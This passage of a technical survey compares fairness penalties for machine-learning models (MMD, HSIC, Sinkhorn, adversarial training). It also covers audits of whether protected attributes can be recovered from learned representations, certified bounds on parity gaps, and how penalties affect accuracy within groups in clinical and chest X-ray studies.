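In that case the equal opportunity gap also doubled, which can happen when a penalty matches whole groups with different base rates. Other penalties of this kind had the same effect, raising the gap to 20.2 points with a penalty on the difference in average predictions and to 18.5 with HSIC. In October 2026, *FairSplit* reported the same pattern on Adult, where all seven rival methods narrowed the parity gap but more than doubled the equal opportunity gap, from 9.3 points to between 21.8 and 34.2. A lender that needs equal opportunity should therefore penalise group differences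 among people with Y = 1, as MinDiff does for Y = 0.

Liu and colleagues conclude that their own Cauchy–Schwarz penalty gives the best balance. For sex on Adult, it reached 83.3% accuracy with a parity gap of 2.4 points and an equal opportunity gap of only 2.3. There are several reasons to doubt that this settles the matter:

- They applied MMD to the representation and the other penalties to the predictions. Matching representations is a stricter condition, which can cost more accuracy in practice.
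- They list the weights they tried for the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty and for four of its rivals, but none for MMD, so nobody can check how carefully they tuned it.
- Their text puts the parity gap of MMD above 14 points in a case that appears to be COMPAS by sex, where their table gives 3.1.
- Two tests of the Cauchy–Schwarz penalty on Adult, both with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, report accuracies of 84.7% and 24.8%.

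The figure of 24.8% equals the share of high earners in Adult, so that model must have predicted a high income for nearly everyone. Its decisions would then have almost no parity gap, but the reported gap is 3.4 points, so at least some of the paper's gaps seem to compare average scores instead of decisions. The results are good evidence that an MMD penalty narrows the parity gap, but only weak evidence that it does so less efficiently than a Cauchy–Schwarz penalty.

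### How other penalties compare

| Penalty | What it measures | Extra work at each training step |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | Distance between the groups' average kernel features | Similarities between pairs of people |
| HSIC | Dependence between Z (or the score) and A | Similarities between pairs of people |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | Angle between the groups' average kernel features | Similarities between pairs of people |
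| Sinkhorn | Smoothed cost of moving one group onto the other | Solving transport problems by repeated approximation |
| Sigmoid IPM | Largest difference in the groups' averages of a single sigmoid function | Searching for that function |
| Adversarial | How well a second network predicts A | Training the second network |

#### HSIC

For two groups, HSIC is the squared MMD in another form. If π₀ and π₁ are the groups' shares of the data, and the kernel on A is 1 for people in the same group and 0 otherwise, then

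HSIC = 2π₀²π₁² · MMD²

This follows because the covariance between the kernel features and membership of either group is π₀π₁ times the difference between the groups' average features, and HSIC adds the squared lengths of the two covariances. On Adult the factor is about 0.096, so an HSIC weight of 10.4 has the same effect as an MMD weight of 1. If HSIC outperforms MMD with two groups, the cause must be something else, such as the layer, kernel, normalisation or tuning. HSIC is more useful when there are many groups or A is continuous, because the same formula covers every case.

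#### Adversarial training

On Adult, adversarial penalties gave the least stable parity gaps in both recent comparisons. Liu and colleagues got an average gap of 16.3 points with an adversarial penalty, no better than without a penalty, and a standard deviation of 7.5 points across runs. In *FairSplit*, the adversarial penalty gave a gap of 6.1 points with a standard deviation of 5.7, compared with 1.9 and 0.5 for an HSIC penalty on the predictions. Adversarial training pits the encoder against a second network, so small changes can give either one the advantage.

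Adversarial training can work well when specialists use it. At λ = 5, Zhao and Gordon's adversarial network was 83.4% accurate on Adult, with a parity gap of 3.2 points. Liu and colleagues' adversarial baseline was less accurate, and its parity gap was five times as wide. Differences in data preparation may explain some of this, but probably not such a large difference in parity gap.

MMD methods have the same problem when developers of competing methods run them. *FairSplit* includes MMD-B-Fair, which penalises the power of a two-sample test. On celebrity photographs, MMD-B-Fair narrowed the parity gap from 52.8 points to an average of 37.1 (standard deviation 13.3), while the HSIC penalty reached 23.9 (standard deviation 1.4). The selected weight for MMD-B-Fair was 0.2, although its inventors had tried weights up to 10,000 on other data. On Adult, MMD-B-Fair did much better, with a gap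 of 3.7 points.

#### Sinkhorn divergence

The Sinkhorn divergence starts from the cheapest way to move the members of one group onto the other, where the cost of each move is the squared distance. It adds a term with weight ε that favours spreading each person's move over many destinations, because this makes the problem much faster to solve. The smoothing also gives two identical groups a nonzero cost, so the definition subtracts it:

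S(P, Q) = OT(P, Q) − ½ OT(P, P) − ½ OT(Q, Q)

Here OT is the smoothed cost, and P and Q are the distributions of Z in the two groups. Unlike a Gaussian kernel, squared distance doesn't level off, so the penalty still pulls the groups together strongly when they are far apart.

Oneto and colleagues compared Sinkhorn with MMD in a setting close to that of the regulator who shares a representation. One encoder serves many related tasks, such as predicting exam scores at different schools, and each task has its own linear head. They trained the encoder on all tasks but one, froze it, and trained a new head for the remaining task without a penalty. The protected attribute was gender, which the encoder didn't receive. The table gives the error and the parity gap on the new tasks, both in percentage points and averaged over 30 repetitions.

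| Penalty | Schools, error / gap | University exams, error / gap | Film ratings, error / gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 / 8.8 | 9.1 / 17.5 | 7.9 / 12.8 |
| MMD, linear kernel | 9.9 / 1.8 | 11.7 / 13.6 | 10.3 / 1.2 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 10.1 / 1.7 | 11.9 / 12.6 | 10.1 / 0.9 |
| Sinkhorn | 10.2 / 1.7 | 11.6 / 11.5 | 9.8 / 0.8 |
| Adversarial (Edwards and Storkey) | 13.4 / 3.2 | 11.0 / 10.1 | 11.5 / 2.2 |

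Sinkhorn and Gaussian MMD have almost identical errors, with differences within one standard deviation. The linear kernel is close behind, but it has an advantage here because the heads are linear too.

Oneto and colleagues describe their penalties as better than or comparable to earlier methods in every setting. For the university exams, though, the adversarial method had both the lowest error and the smallest gap of the penalised methods, all of which left most of the gap in place.

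Oneto and colleagues prove that the squared MMD on a new task is, on average, unlikely to exceed the average on the training tasks by much more than a multiple of √(r/T), where r is the number of components in Z and T is the number of tasks. The proof needs a formula for the estimate's bias and a limit on how fast the estimate changes as Z changes. Both are available for MMD, but they had neither for Sinkhorn. MMD looks like the better default because it gives similar results with less computation and has a stronger guarantee.

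#### Sigmoid IPM

An integral probability metric, or IPM, is the largest difference between two groups in the average of any function from a chosen set. The MMD uses functions with a kernel norm of at most 1, while the sigmoid IPM uses S-shaped functions of a weighted sum of Z. These resemble the scores of a logistic regression, so the sigmoid IPM is more informative about the heads that people commonly train, although the search for the function with the largest difference can miss it. In Deka and Sutherland's transfer experiment, the sigmoid IPM was slightly more accurate than MMD-B-Fair but less fair.

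### A baseline that needs no penalty

If only the decisions matter, an ordinary model with a separate cutoff for each group gives another curve to plot. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) took the probabilities from a logistic regression on Adult, tried 100 cutoffs for each group, and kept the combinations that no other combination dominated. Their curve was clearly better than the curve from a method that builds fairness into training. The comparison favors the cutoffs because the paper picked the best of 10,000 combinations on the same data it used to measure them, but with 40,222 people in that data, the effect should be small.

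This baseline takes minutes to compute. If it beats the penalised models, a penalty is worthwhile only when the lender can't use A when making the decision or when other companies will receive Z.

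## Testing whether the attribute can still be recovered

Before a regulator shares Z with other companies, it needs to know how well they could predict A from Z. The MMD at the end of training is not enough to tell, because training adjusts the encoder to make that number small. The MMD can be small even when A is still recoverable, because the groups may differ in a pattern that the kernel can't detect, like the earlier interleaved grid. A flexible encoder may also match the groups more closely in its training data than among new people. An MMD well above the noise does show that the groups differ, and so that the encoder has failed to hide A.

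### The audit step by step

1. Freeze the encoder and encode people who were not in its training data. Put some of them in a set for training probes and the rest in a set for testing them.
2. Train probes of increasing strength to predict A from Z: a logistic regression, then ensembles of decision trees, then neural networks, then an automated search over many types of model.
3. Score each probe on the test set. Compare its accuracy with the larger group's share of the population, its balanced accuracy with 50% and its AUC with 0.5.
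4. Run a two-sample test with a kernel trained to tell the groups apart.
5. Train heads for new labels on Z without any fairness penalty, and measure their gaps.

Testing requires fresh data because a gap that looks small on the data used for tuning can be larger on new people. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, trained several methods on 20 random training sets each and tuned them to keep the demographic parity gap under a limit. Four methods could meet the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data, even when predicting the same label.

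Accuracy alone can fail to reveal a leak when one group is much larger than the other. Suppose group 0 makes up 76% of the population, and Z is 1 for 15% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, and 0 otherwise. Even among people with Z = 1, 54% belong to group 0. The most accurate probe therefore guesses group 0 for everyone and is right 76% of the time, the same as without Z.

Balanced accuracy is the average, across the groups, of the share of members that the probe identifies correctly. A probe that guesses group 1 whenever Z = 1 correctly identifies 85% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, so its balanced accuracy is 62.5%. The AUC is the probability that a random member of group 1 gets a higher score than a random member of group 0, with ties counting half. Here it is 0.625, so both measures detect the leak.

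Balanced accuracy also converts directly into a demographic parity gap. If a probe guesses group 1 for a share r₁ of group 1 and a share r₀ of group 0, its balanced accuracy is ½(r₁ + 1 − r₀), so

r₁ − r₀ = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

A recipient could use the probe as a head, approving everyone it assigns to group 1. A balanced accuracy of 62.5% therefore proves that some head has a parity gap of 25 points. If the probe were the best possible, no head could have a wider gap. An auditor never knows whether a probe is the best possible, so failing to find a leak with one doesn't rule out a leak.

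A weak probe can miss a protected attribute that a stronger probe recovers. Suppose Z consists of two fair coin flips, coded 0 and 1, and people belong to group 1 exactly when the flips differ. Neither flip alone reveals anything about the group. A logistic regression fitted to enough people gives both flips a weight close to zero and does no better than guessing, but a decision tree that checks one flip and then the other identifies everyone's group.

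Small test sets limit how precisely any probe can measure leakage. A typical German credit test set has 93 women and 207 men, so the balanced accuracy of a probe that guesses at random has a standard error of about three points. A result of 54% is therefore consistent both with no leak and with a head whose parity gap is well above 10 points.

#### The two-sample test

The test in step 4 uses a Gaussian kernel on the output of a small neural network applied to Z. The auditor trains the network and the kernel's bandwidth on one part of the data to maximize the test's power, then computes the MMD on the other part. The auditor again sets the threshold by shuffling the group labels.

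Deka and Sutherland repeated a test of this kind on samples of 64 people and counted how often it detected a difference. The test combines weak evidence from everyone in the sample, whereas a probe is judged on its guesses about individuals. The test can therefore detect a difference that hardly changes any single guess, which is why it found differences in representations that had passed their neural-network probes.

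The result depends on the sample size, though. The test may miss a difference with 64 people that it would easily detect with 6,400, and with enough people it will also detect differences too small to matter. So the test is better at detecting a leak than at measuring how serious the leak is. The network may also fail to find a pattern that is there.

#### New tasks

The last step imitates an ordinary recipient who wants to predict something else and isn't trying to recover A. *FairSplit* used features from CLIP, an image model, to train an encoder that predicts whether a celebrity has high cheekbones while hiding gender. A new linear head, trained on Z without a penalty, then predicted whether the person was young. Its parity gap was 9.1 points, compared with 21.4 points when the encoder was trained without a penalty.

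A neural-network probe still recovered gender from the cheekbone encoder's Z with a balanced accuracy of 97.2%. The narrower gap benefited that recipient, but a different recipient could have built a head with a gap of 94 points. An auditor should therefore include new labels that are strongly related to A, since heads trained to predict those labels can gain the most accuracy from any remaining information about A.

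### Eight methods and an automated probe

Cerrato and colleagues audited eight methods on six datasets, fitting about 225,000 models and 110,000 automated probes. The datasets were Adult, COMPAS, German credit, a bank's marketing records, and the ACS income data for Alaska and Hawaii. They chose those two states because an automated search predicted race from the input features much better than a linear model did, so a weak probe would probably miss a leak there.

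For each method and dataset, they randomly split the data 15 times. For each split, they tried 100 settings without a fairness penalty and kept the one that best predicted Y. They then retrained the model at 11 penalty weights from w = 0 to w = 1 and took Z from the second-to-last layer. Finally, they used an automated tool to search for the model that best predicted A from Z.

Decisions became fairer as the weight rose. The eight methods had roughly the same trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but they differed sharply in how well they hid A.

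| Method | How it tries to hide A | Noise or rounding in Z | Probes at high weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Fair Representations | Balanced assignment to prototypes | Neither, in the software used | Often well above chance |
| Adversarial classifier | Second network predicts A | Neither | Often well above chance |
| Normalizing flow | Moves A into one component, then deletes it | Neither | Often well above chance |
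| Deep Domain Confusion | MMD | Neither | Often well above chance |
| Variational Fair Autoencoder | MMD and a shared prior | Noise | Near chance |
| Independent conditional autoencoder | Limit on mutual information | Noise | Near chance |
| BinaryMI | Limit on mutual information | Both | Near chance |
| DetBinaryMI | Limit on mutual information | Rounding | Near chance |

A classifier can make fair decisions even if its representation doesn't hide the protected attribute. The adversarial classifier had the best trade-off of all eight methods on COMPAS, yet its representation still contained information about race.

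Deep Domain Confusion and the Variational Fair Autoencoder both use an MMD penalty, so the choice of MMD can't explain why only one leaked. Noise is one possible explanation, but the autoencoder also has a prior and receives A as input. Cerrato and colleagues also don't state which kernel they used for Deep Domain Confusion, and a linear kernel would have compared only the groups' averages.

The range of weights may also matter. On the scale used here, w = 0.9 corresponds to λ = 9, a modest weight given how small squared MMD typically is. The only higher setting, w = 1, drops the prediction error from the loss.

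BinaryMI and DetBinaryMI differ only in whether the binary units in Z are random. Recovery of the protected attribute approached chance with both, so rounding seems to have been enough to hide it without noise.

### A theorem about one-to-one networks

Cerrato and colleagues explain the leaks with a theorem about mutual information. The mutual information I(Z; A) measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about A, and it is zero exactly when Z is independent of A. They claim that in a deterministic network with one-to-one activation functions, every layer satisfies

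I(Z; A) = I(X; A)

A network layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to each resulting number. Common one-to-one activation functions include tanh and the sigmoid. The argument is that if different inputs always produce different representations, someone who knows the representation Z could in principle work out the input X. Z would then contain exactly as much information about the protected attribute A as X does, and no penalty could remove any of it.

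The argument is correct for a network that is one-to-one as a whole, but one-to-one activations don't guarantee this, because the weights can map different inputs to the same value before the activation function is applied. Suppose X consists of two independent standard normal numbers, x₁ and x₂, and people belong to group 1 when x₁ > x₂. The encoder Z = tanh(x₁ + x₂) is deterministic and has a one-to-one activation. Everyone's group can be computed from X, but Z is independent of it, because the sum and difference of two such numbers are independent. The theorem therefore also requires weight matrices that keep different inputs distinct, although Cerrato and colleagues say it holds even when Z has fewer components than X.

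The theorem is more relevant to data made of whole numbers and categories, like most of Adult. With a finite list of possible inputs, almost any choice of weights gives each input a different Z, even if Z is a single number. Suppose an input column s records sex as 0 or 1, and training shrinks its weight until Z = age + 0.001·s, with age in whole years. The last term would barely affect an MMD penalty with a bandwidth of several years, but anyone could read each person's sex from the third decimal place. Training would have to make the weight exactly zero to remove this difference, and gradient descent rarely does that.

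Even when Z retains all the information about A, a recipient may be unable to use it. For example, an encoder could replace each possible input with a different random number, chosen once and then fixed. This encoder is one-to-one, so it keeps all the information about A. But a probe can learn only the codes in its training data and has to guess for any new one, unless the recipient can run the encoder and look up which input produces which code. Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge this gap between the information a representation contains and what a classifier can extract. The theorem therefore shows that certain encoders can't hide A in principle, but it doesn't predict how well a given probe will recover A.

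Their own experiments also suggest that some of the leaks have a simpler cause, ineffective training. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, a very common activation, because ReLU turns every negative number into zero and so isn't one-to-one. Yet a ReLU version of the adversarial classifier also leaked, and raising the penalty weight made little difference to the probes' results. Ineffective training may therefore also explain much of the leakage where the theorem does apply.

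### Why noise and rounding help

The theorem doesn't apply to an encoder that rounds, because rounding merges inputs. In the age example, rounding Z to whole years removes the third decimal place, and with it the information about sex. Computer arithmetic already does some rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid returns exactly 1 for every input above about 17, so 18 and 20 give the same output. Rounding makes it possible to remove sex but doesn't guarantee it, since even a one-bit representation can still record sex. Training therefore still needs a penalty that balances the groups within each rounded value.

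The theorem does not apply when the encoder adds noise, because the same input can then produce different representations, so Z no longer identifies X. Suppose Z is 0 for men and 0.1 for women. Without noise, a probe can classify everyone correctly, but if the encoder adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the best probe has a balanced accuracy of only 52%. An encoder could make the noise matter little by moving the groups to 0 and 10. In a variational autoencoder, the prior discourages this by penalising representations far from zero.

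Averaging several draws for the same person weakens this protection. In the example, the best balanced accuracy rises to 64% with 50 draws and 84% with 400. *FairNVT* (2026), which adds noise to an image model's representations, tests attackers with 3 and 10 hidden layers and attackers that average 5 or 50 draws, and finds that averaging makes the sensitive information easier to recover. A regulator that relies on noise should therefore draw Z once for each person, store it, and never release a second draw or the underlying mean.

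### Deterministic encoders that passed

Deka and Sutherland's encoders add no noise and use leaky ReLU, a one-to-one activation, yet their neural-network probes did no better than always guessing the larger group. In October 2026, *FairSplit* probed the same method, MMD-B-Fair, on Adult and got a very different result. The table gives the parity gap of each model's decisions and the balanced accuracy of two probes that predict sex.

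| Method | Parity gap (points) | Linear probe | Neural-network probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 19.4 | 71.7% | 79.1% |
| MMD-B-Fair | 3.7 | 68.9% | 79.3% |
| HSIC on predictions | 1.9 | 72.0% | 78.6% |
| *FairSplit* | 1.0 | 60.5% | 78.5% |

MMD-B-Fair removed four-fifths of the gap in decisions, but the neural network could predict sex from the method's representation as well as from one learned without a penalty. The network's balanced accuracy of 79.3% means that some classifier on this representation has a parity gap of about 59 points.

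The penalty weight is the most likely reason for the disagreement, since a strong penalty may well keep a probe from recovering the attribute when a weak one does not. *FairSplit* used a weight of only 0.5 on Adult because it required a minimum average precision, while Deka and Sutherland went up to 10,000.

Their scoring may also have hidden some leakage. On COMPAS and Heritage Health, they compared the probes' accuracy with the larger group's share, which can miss a leak, as in the example with a 76% majority. On Adult, the test set is balanced, but the probes may have been trained on twice as many men as women. A probe with only weak evidence would then predict "man" for everyone and score exactly 50% on the test set.

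Deka and Sutherland used a grid of bandwidths, whereas *FairSplit*'s own method uses a single Gaussian kernel in its HSIC penalty. That method made sex much harder for the linear probe to predict, but hardly any harder for the neural network. A bandwidth that is too wide would produce this pattern, because the kernel then mainly compares the groups' averages. None of the three studies ran an automated search, scored by AUC, on an encoder trained with many kernels and a penalty weight in the thousands, so nobody knows whether such an encoder would pass that test.

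Other work from 2026 also finds that weak tests overstate how well methods hide an attribute. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, report that existing methods for removing attributes from representations remain vulnerable to nonlinear probes, and that guarding against such probes makes the representations less useful for prediction. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) includes the MMD method of Saillenfest and Lemberger among nonlinear methods that give only limited guarantees of complete removal. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), even a logistic regression recovered considerable information about the attributes after adversarial training.

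*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) is harder to assess. It uses adversarial training on ACS income data from Alabama and reports that linear probes predict the protected attribute with an AUC of 0.542. This is good evidence that little linear information remains. But on representations from *FairSplit*'s encoder for cheekbones and similar tasks, linear probes scored between 50% and 64% while neural networks scored 89% or more, so a low linear score is a reason to try a stronger probe before sharing Z.

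### Certified limits on any head

Probes can't assure recipients that the attribute is unrecoverable, because someone may always train a better probe. A certificate instead sets an upper limit on the parity gap of every possible head. *FARE* obtains one by restricting the encoder to a finite set of representations. The encoder is a decision tree that gives everyone in the same leaf the same Z. Any head must therefore treat everyone in a leaf alike, so an auditor can find the worst head by counting how many people from each group are in each leaf.

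Suppose a tree has three leaves, which contain 50%, 30% and 20% of the men and 30%, 30% and 40% of the women. A head that approves only the first leaf, where men are overrepresented, approves 50% of the men and 30% of the women. This gap of 20 points is the widest any head can have, however complex it is.

These percentages come from a sample, so *FARE* adds margins for sampling error in the groups' overall shares, the mix of groups within each leaf, and the size of the leaves. The final limit holds with 95% confidence for new people from the same population, whatever the shape of the distribution or the type of head.

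In one test on Heritage Health, a classifier trained on the representation was 79.3% accurate and had a parity gap of 26.2 points, below the certified upper bound of 39.1 points. *FARE* then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had considerably larger gaps than the original classifier, but all stayed below the bound.

Because of this restriction, the most accurate *FARE* models were up to 1.5 percentage points less accurate than a model trained on the original data. The certificates can also be loose. On five new tasks from Heritage Health, *FARE* always found a representation with a measured gap of at most 5 points, but the certificates for those representations ranged from 12 to 57 points. Part of this difference is expected, because a certificate bounds the gap for the worst possible head, while the measured gap is for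 one ordinary head.

The rest comes from sampling error, which grows as the leaves get smaller. With two equally large groups and 100 leaves of 100 held-out people each, the certificate would be roughly 35 points even if every leaf were perfectly balanced. With 10,000 people in each leaf, it would be about 3.5 points.

The counting procedure works for any encoder with a finite number of outputs, so a developer could group an MMD-trained encoder's representations into cells, share only the cell numbers, and certify those. *FARE* warns that cells chosen without regard to fairness, such as ordinary clusters, are likely to give a poor trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Clustering after an MMD penalty has balanced the groups might do better, but *FARE* doesn't test this.

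Luo and colleagues' method, FRG, lets the user choose a limit on the parity gap and a confidence level. It sets aside part of the training data and trains an adversary on the rest to predict A from Z. It then uses the data it set aside to compute an upper confidence bound on the adversary's parity gap, and returns no encoder if that bound exceeds the user's limit. In tests on Adult, Heritage Health and ACS income data, FRG kept the gap below the limit in at least 90% of runs, as intended, and nearly always returned an encoder.

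Luo and colleagues found that *FARE*'s limits were often several times the gap that the user wanted, and FRG's limits are much tighter. But FRG's proof assumes the best possible adversary, and in practice the adversary is a trained network. The confidence level accounts for bad luck in sampling but not for patterns that the network fails to find. FRG therefore provides a rigorous version of the probe test, whereas *FARE*'s limit covers every head.

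### Representations for unknown tasks

These tests and certificates apply only to the population from which the auditor drew the data. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove that no useful representation can guarantee demographic parity for every population. If a head approves some people and rejects others, then one group must include some approved people and the other some rejected people. In a population of only those people, the head approves all of one group and none of the other, so its gap is 100 points.

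Real changes are rarely so extreme. If the distribution of Z shifts by a total variation distance of at most t₀ in group 0 and t₁ in group 1, the gap of any head grows by at most t₀ + t₁. Shifts of 0.05 in each group could therefore widen a gap of 2 points to at most 12 points.

Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank branch that has 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other, while the training data had twice as many people from the second group as from the first. The example is misleading because demographic parity compares the groups' approval rates, which don't depend on how large the groups are. The guarantee fails when applicants differ from people of the same group in the training data, for instance if a branch near a factory attracts men with steadier jobs. A regulator should repeat the audit when that happens.

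Their second result concerns equalized odds for two labels in the same population, such as repaying a loan and making an insurance claim. Unless the groups have equal base rates on both labels, a representation can't guarantee equalized odds for every head on both tasks and also allow perfect prediction of both labels.

The proof uses each label as a head for the other task. If Z allows perfect prediction of claims, a head can approve exactly the people who will claim. Equalized odds on the loan task then requires male and female repayers to claim at the same rate, and likewise for defaulters. Reversing the roles requires male and female claimants to repay at the same rate, and likewise for non-claimants. Together, these conditions fix the proportions of all four combinations of repaying and claiming, so those proportions, and therefore both base rates, are the same for men and women. The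 theorem should also exclude the case where the second label is the opposite of the first, because the conditions then hold whatever the base rates are.

Perfect prediction is a demanding requirement, so the theorem does not rule out approximate guarantees. *Fair Representation* (2021) shows that a representation can satisfy seven definitions of group fairness, exactly if the known conflicts among them disappear and approximately otherwise, with a trade-off between fairness and how well the representation separates the labels.

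Lechner and colleagues also show that two features that are each perfectly fair alone can be completely unfair together. In the earlier coin-flip example, if Z contains one flip and a recipient has the other, no test on Z alone can detect the group, yet the recipient can identify everyone's group. A regulator therefore has to audit Z together with the other data that recipients are likely to hold.

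## What happens to accuracy inside each group

Overall accuracy and the size of a fairness gap don't show who gained and who lost from a penalty. Suppose four models screen two groups for a disease, and 100 people in each group have it. The table shows how many of those 100 each model flags. Each model also flags 10% of the healthy people in each group.

| Model | Sick people flagged, group 0 | Sick people flagged, group 1 | Gap (points) |
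|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Group 1 improves | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Group 0 gets worse | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Both get worse | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The last three models all satisfy equalized odds, so a conditional MMD penalty on their decisions is zero. The second row is better only in its prediction error. But a penalty can't supply information about group 1 that X lacks. If the recorded symptoms are less informative about the disease in group 1, the second row may be unattainable, and a large λ then leads to the third or fourth.

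The loss to group 0 can be measured in AUC, the probability that a random person with Y = 1 scores higher than a random person with Y = 0. This equals the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of sick people flagged against the share of healthy people flagged as the cutoff moves. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, point out that matching the scores within each label gives all groups the same ROC curve, and so the same AUC. If the best attainable AUC is 0.90 in group 0 and 0.80 in group 1, exact conditional matching leaves group 0 at least 0.10 below its best.

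Marginal matching doesn't have to lower the AUC within either group, because that AUC depends only on how the model ranks the group's members. A model that can tell the groups apart can raise the scores in one and lower them in the other, without changing the order within either, until the distributions match. The adjusted scores no longer equal the true risks.

### Twenty-five tests on health records

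Pfohl and colleagues measured these effects in three databases: hospital records from Stanford (198,644 patients), US insurance claims (8,074,571 patients) and intensive-care records from Boston (26,170 patients). The outcomes included death in hospital, a long stay and readmission within 30 days. The attributes were age, sex, and race and ethnicity, but the claims data lacked race and ethnicity. This gave 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute.

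For each combination, they trained neural networks with six penalties. Three used the MMD with a Gaussian kernel, and three used the squared difference in average predictions. Each set had one penalty for demographic parity, one for equalized odds and one for equal opportunity. All six compared each group with the whole population and acted on the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, not on Z. The penalty weight λ ranged from 0.001 to 10 in ten steps.

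Even without a penalty, the models served some groups much better than others. The table shows the results for predicting readmission at Stanford.

| Group | Patients | Readmission rate | AUC without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 29,460 | 5.4% | 0.78 |
| Black | 7,813 | 5.8% | 0.66 |
| Hispanic | 33,742 | 5.4% | 0.77 |
| Other | 20,270 | 4.4% | 0.80 |
| White | 107,359 | 4.9% | 0.71 |

With few exceptions, raising the weight on a conditional penalty steadily worsened performance in every group. The ROC argument predicts a loss for groups that start with a high AUC, but groups with a low AUC also got worse. In one case, an equal-opportunity penalty for age cut the demographic parity violation from 0.041 to 0.0010 at λ = 10, while AUC fell sharply in all age groups. Both results would occur if the model gave nearly the same score to every patient.

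Marginal penalties had more varied effects. Some lowered performance as much as the conditional penalties did, some changed it little, and a few improved it for at least one group. For Black patients in the table, a demographic parity penalty with λ = 3.6 raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.69. This gain is uncertain because the test set contains only about 45 Black patients who returned to hospital within 30 days, which gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.045. The standard error of the difference is smaller because both models score the same patients, but chance could still explain much of the gain.

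Occasionally a penalty failed to reduce the violation it targeted. When Pfohl and colleagues penalised violations of equal opportunity between men and women in predicting readmission, the violation rose from 0.0056 to 0.0069 at the largest penalty weight.

A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk go on to have the outcome. Conditional penalties generally worsened calibration in every group, while marginal penalties often had little effect. Both could also make the same score correspond to different risks in different groups, though large effects of this kind were mostly limited to a few groups.

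Pfohl and colleagues conclude that penalties worsen performance within groups almost everywhere. Their results support this well for conditional penalties but less well for marginal ones. They also caution that limiting the violation to a fixed amount, instead of penalizing it, might reduce accuracy less.

### Chest X-rays

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues found similar losses with medical images in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022). They used 376,206 X-rays from Boston and 222,792 from Stanford, and trained networks to recognise a fracture, a collapsed lung or an image with no abnormal finding. They compared ordinary training with nine alternatives, including MMDMatch, which uses the equalized-odds MMD penalty of Pfohl and colleagues.

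For the "no finding" label in Boston, MMDMatch achieved equalized odds between ethnic groups only at large values of λ, where AUC was far lower and calibration much worse. No group benefited at any value of λ, because whenever the model correctly flagged more positive cases in a group, it also wrongly flagged more negative ones. An adversarial penalty and a penalty on average scores led to the same outcome. When Zhang and colleagues instead chose λ to maximise the AUC of the worst-off group, the chosen values were small and hardly narrowed the gaps.

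None of the methods beat simple balancing, which shows the network more images from small groups until every group appears equally often.

The fracture results are a weak test of matching. Only 1.7% of the Boston images show a fracture, so a batch of 64 contains about one, which leaves almost no data for computing the MMD among people with fractures. The "no finding" label is common enough, at 40% of images, but it is unreliable. Software extracted it from radiologists' written reports, and when a radiologist checked 1,200 reports with this label, it was right only 64.1% of the time. It was least accurate for patients over 80, which may explain part of the gap in measured performance between age groups.

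Later studies mostly agree. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tuned 13 methods on seven image datasets and compared each group's results with those of a carefully tuned ordinary model. It did not test the MMD but did include GapReg, which penalises disparities between groups directly. On test data, GapReg made results worse for both groups on five of the seven datasets, and better for one group but worse for the other on the remaining two. The table gives three examples, with accuracy for the first dataset and AUC for the other two.

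| Data and attribute | Better-off group | Worse-off group | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photographs, gender | 90.5 → 89.1 | 83.8 → 83.2 | 6.8 → 5.9 |
| Skin lesions, age | 88.8 → 85.6 | 84.7 → 82.6 | 4.1 → 3.1 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 91.3 → 90.4 | 88.4 → 88.5 | 2.9 → 1.8 |

In the first two rows, the gap narrowed only because the better-off group lost more accuracy. Reporting only the last column would make all three rows look like improvements.

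Another study of chest X-rays, *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026), compared six strategies and found no significant difference in how much AUC varied between subgroups. One version of a method that alters the images to obscure the patient's attributes had the lowest AUC for the worst-off subgroup.

*FairLLaVA* (2026) shows that large losses are not inevitable, although its task is writing chest X-ray reports rather than predicting a single label. Its fine-tuning method substantially narrowed the gaps between demographic groups while keeping report quality close to that of the best existing model. It scored 34.3 on a measure of report quality, compared with 9.4 for an adversarial method.

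### The conflict with calibration

If a score is calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate. Demographic parity at every cutoff requires both groups to have the same distribution of scores, and therefore the same average. A model can satisfy parity and be calibrated within both groups only if their base rates are equal. In the lending example, where 60% of men and 40% of women would repay, suppose a marginal penalty brings both average scores to 0.5. The scores then understate men's chance of repaying by ten percentage points on average and overstate women's by the same amount.

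In medicine this can defeat the purpose of the model. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, give the example of breast cancer, which a useful model has to predict more often in women than in men.

Matching the scores within each label also conflicts with calibration. Suppose that, in both groups, a certain score is twice as common among people who would repay as among those who would default. By Bayes' rule, the odds of repayment at that score are 2 × 60/40 = 3 for men and 2 × 40/60 = 1.33 for women. A man with that score therefore has a 75% chance of repaying, while a woman with the same score has a 57% chance. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the scores separate the two labels perfectly.

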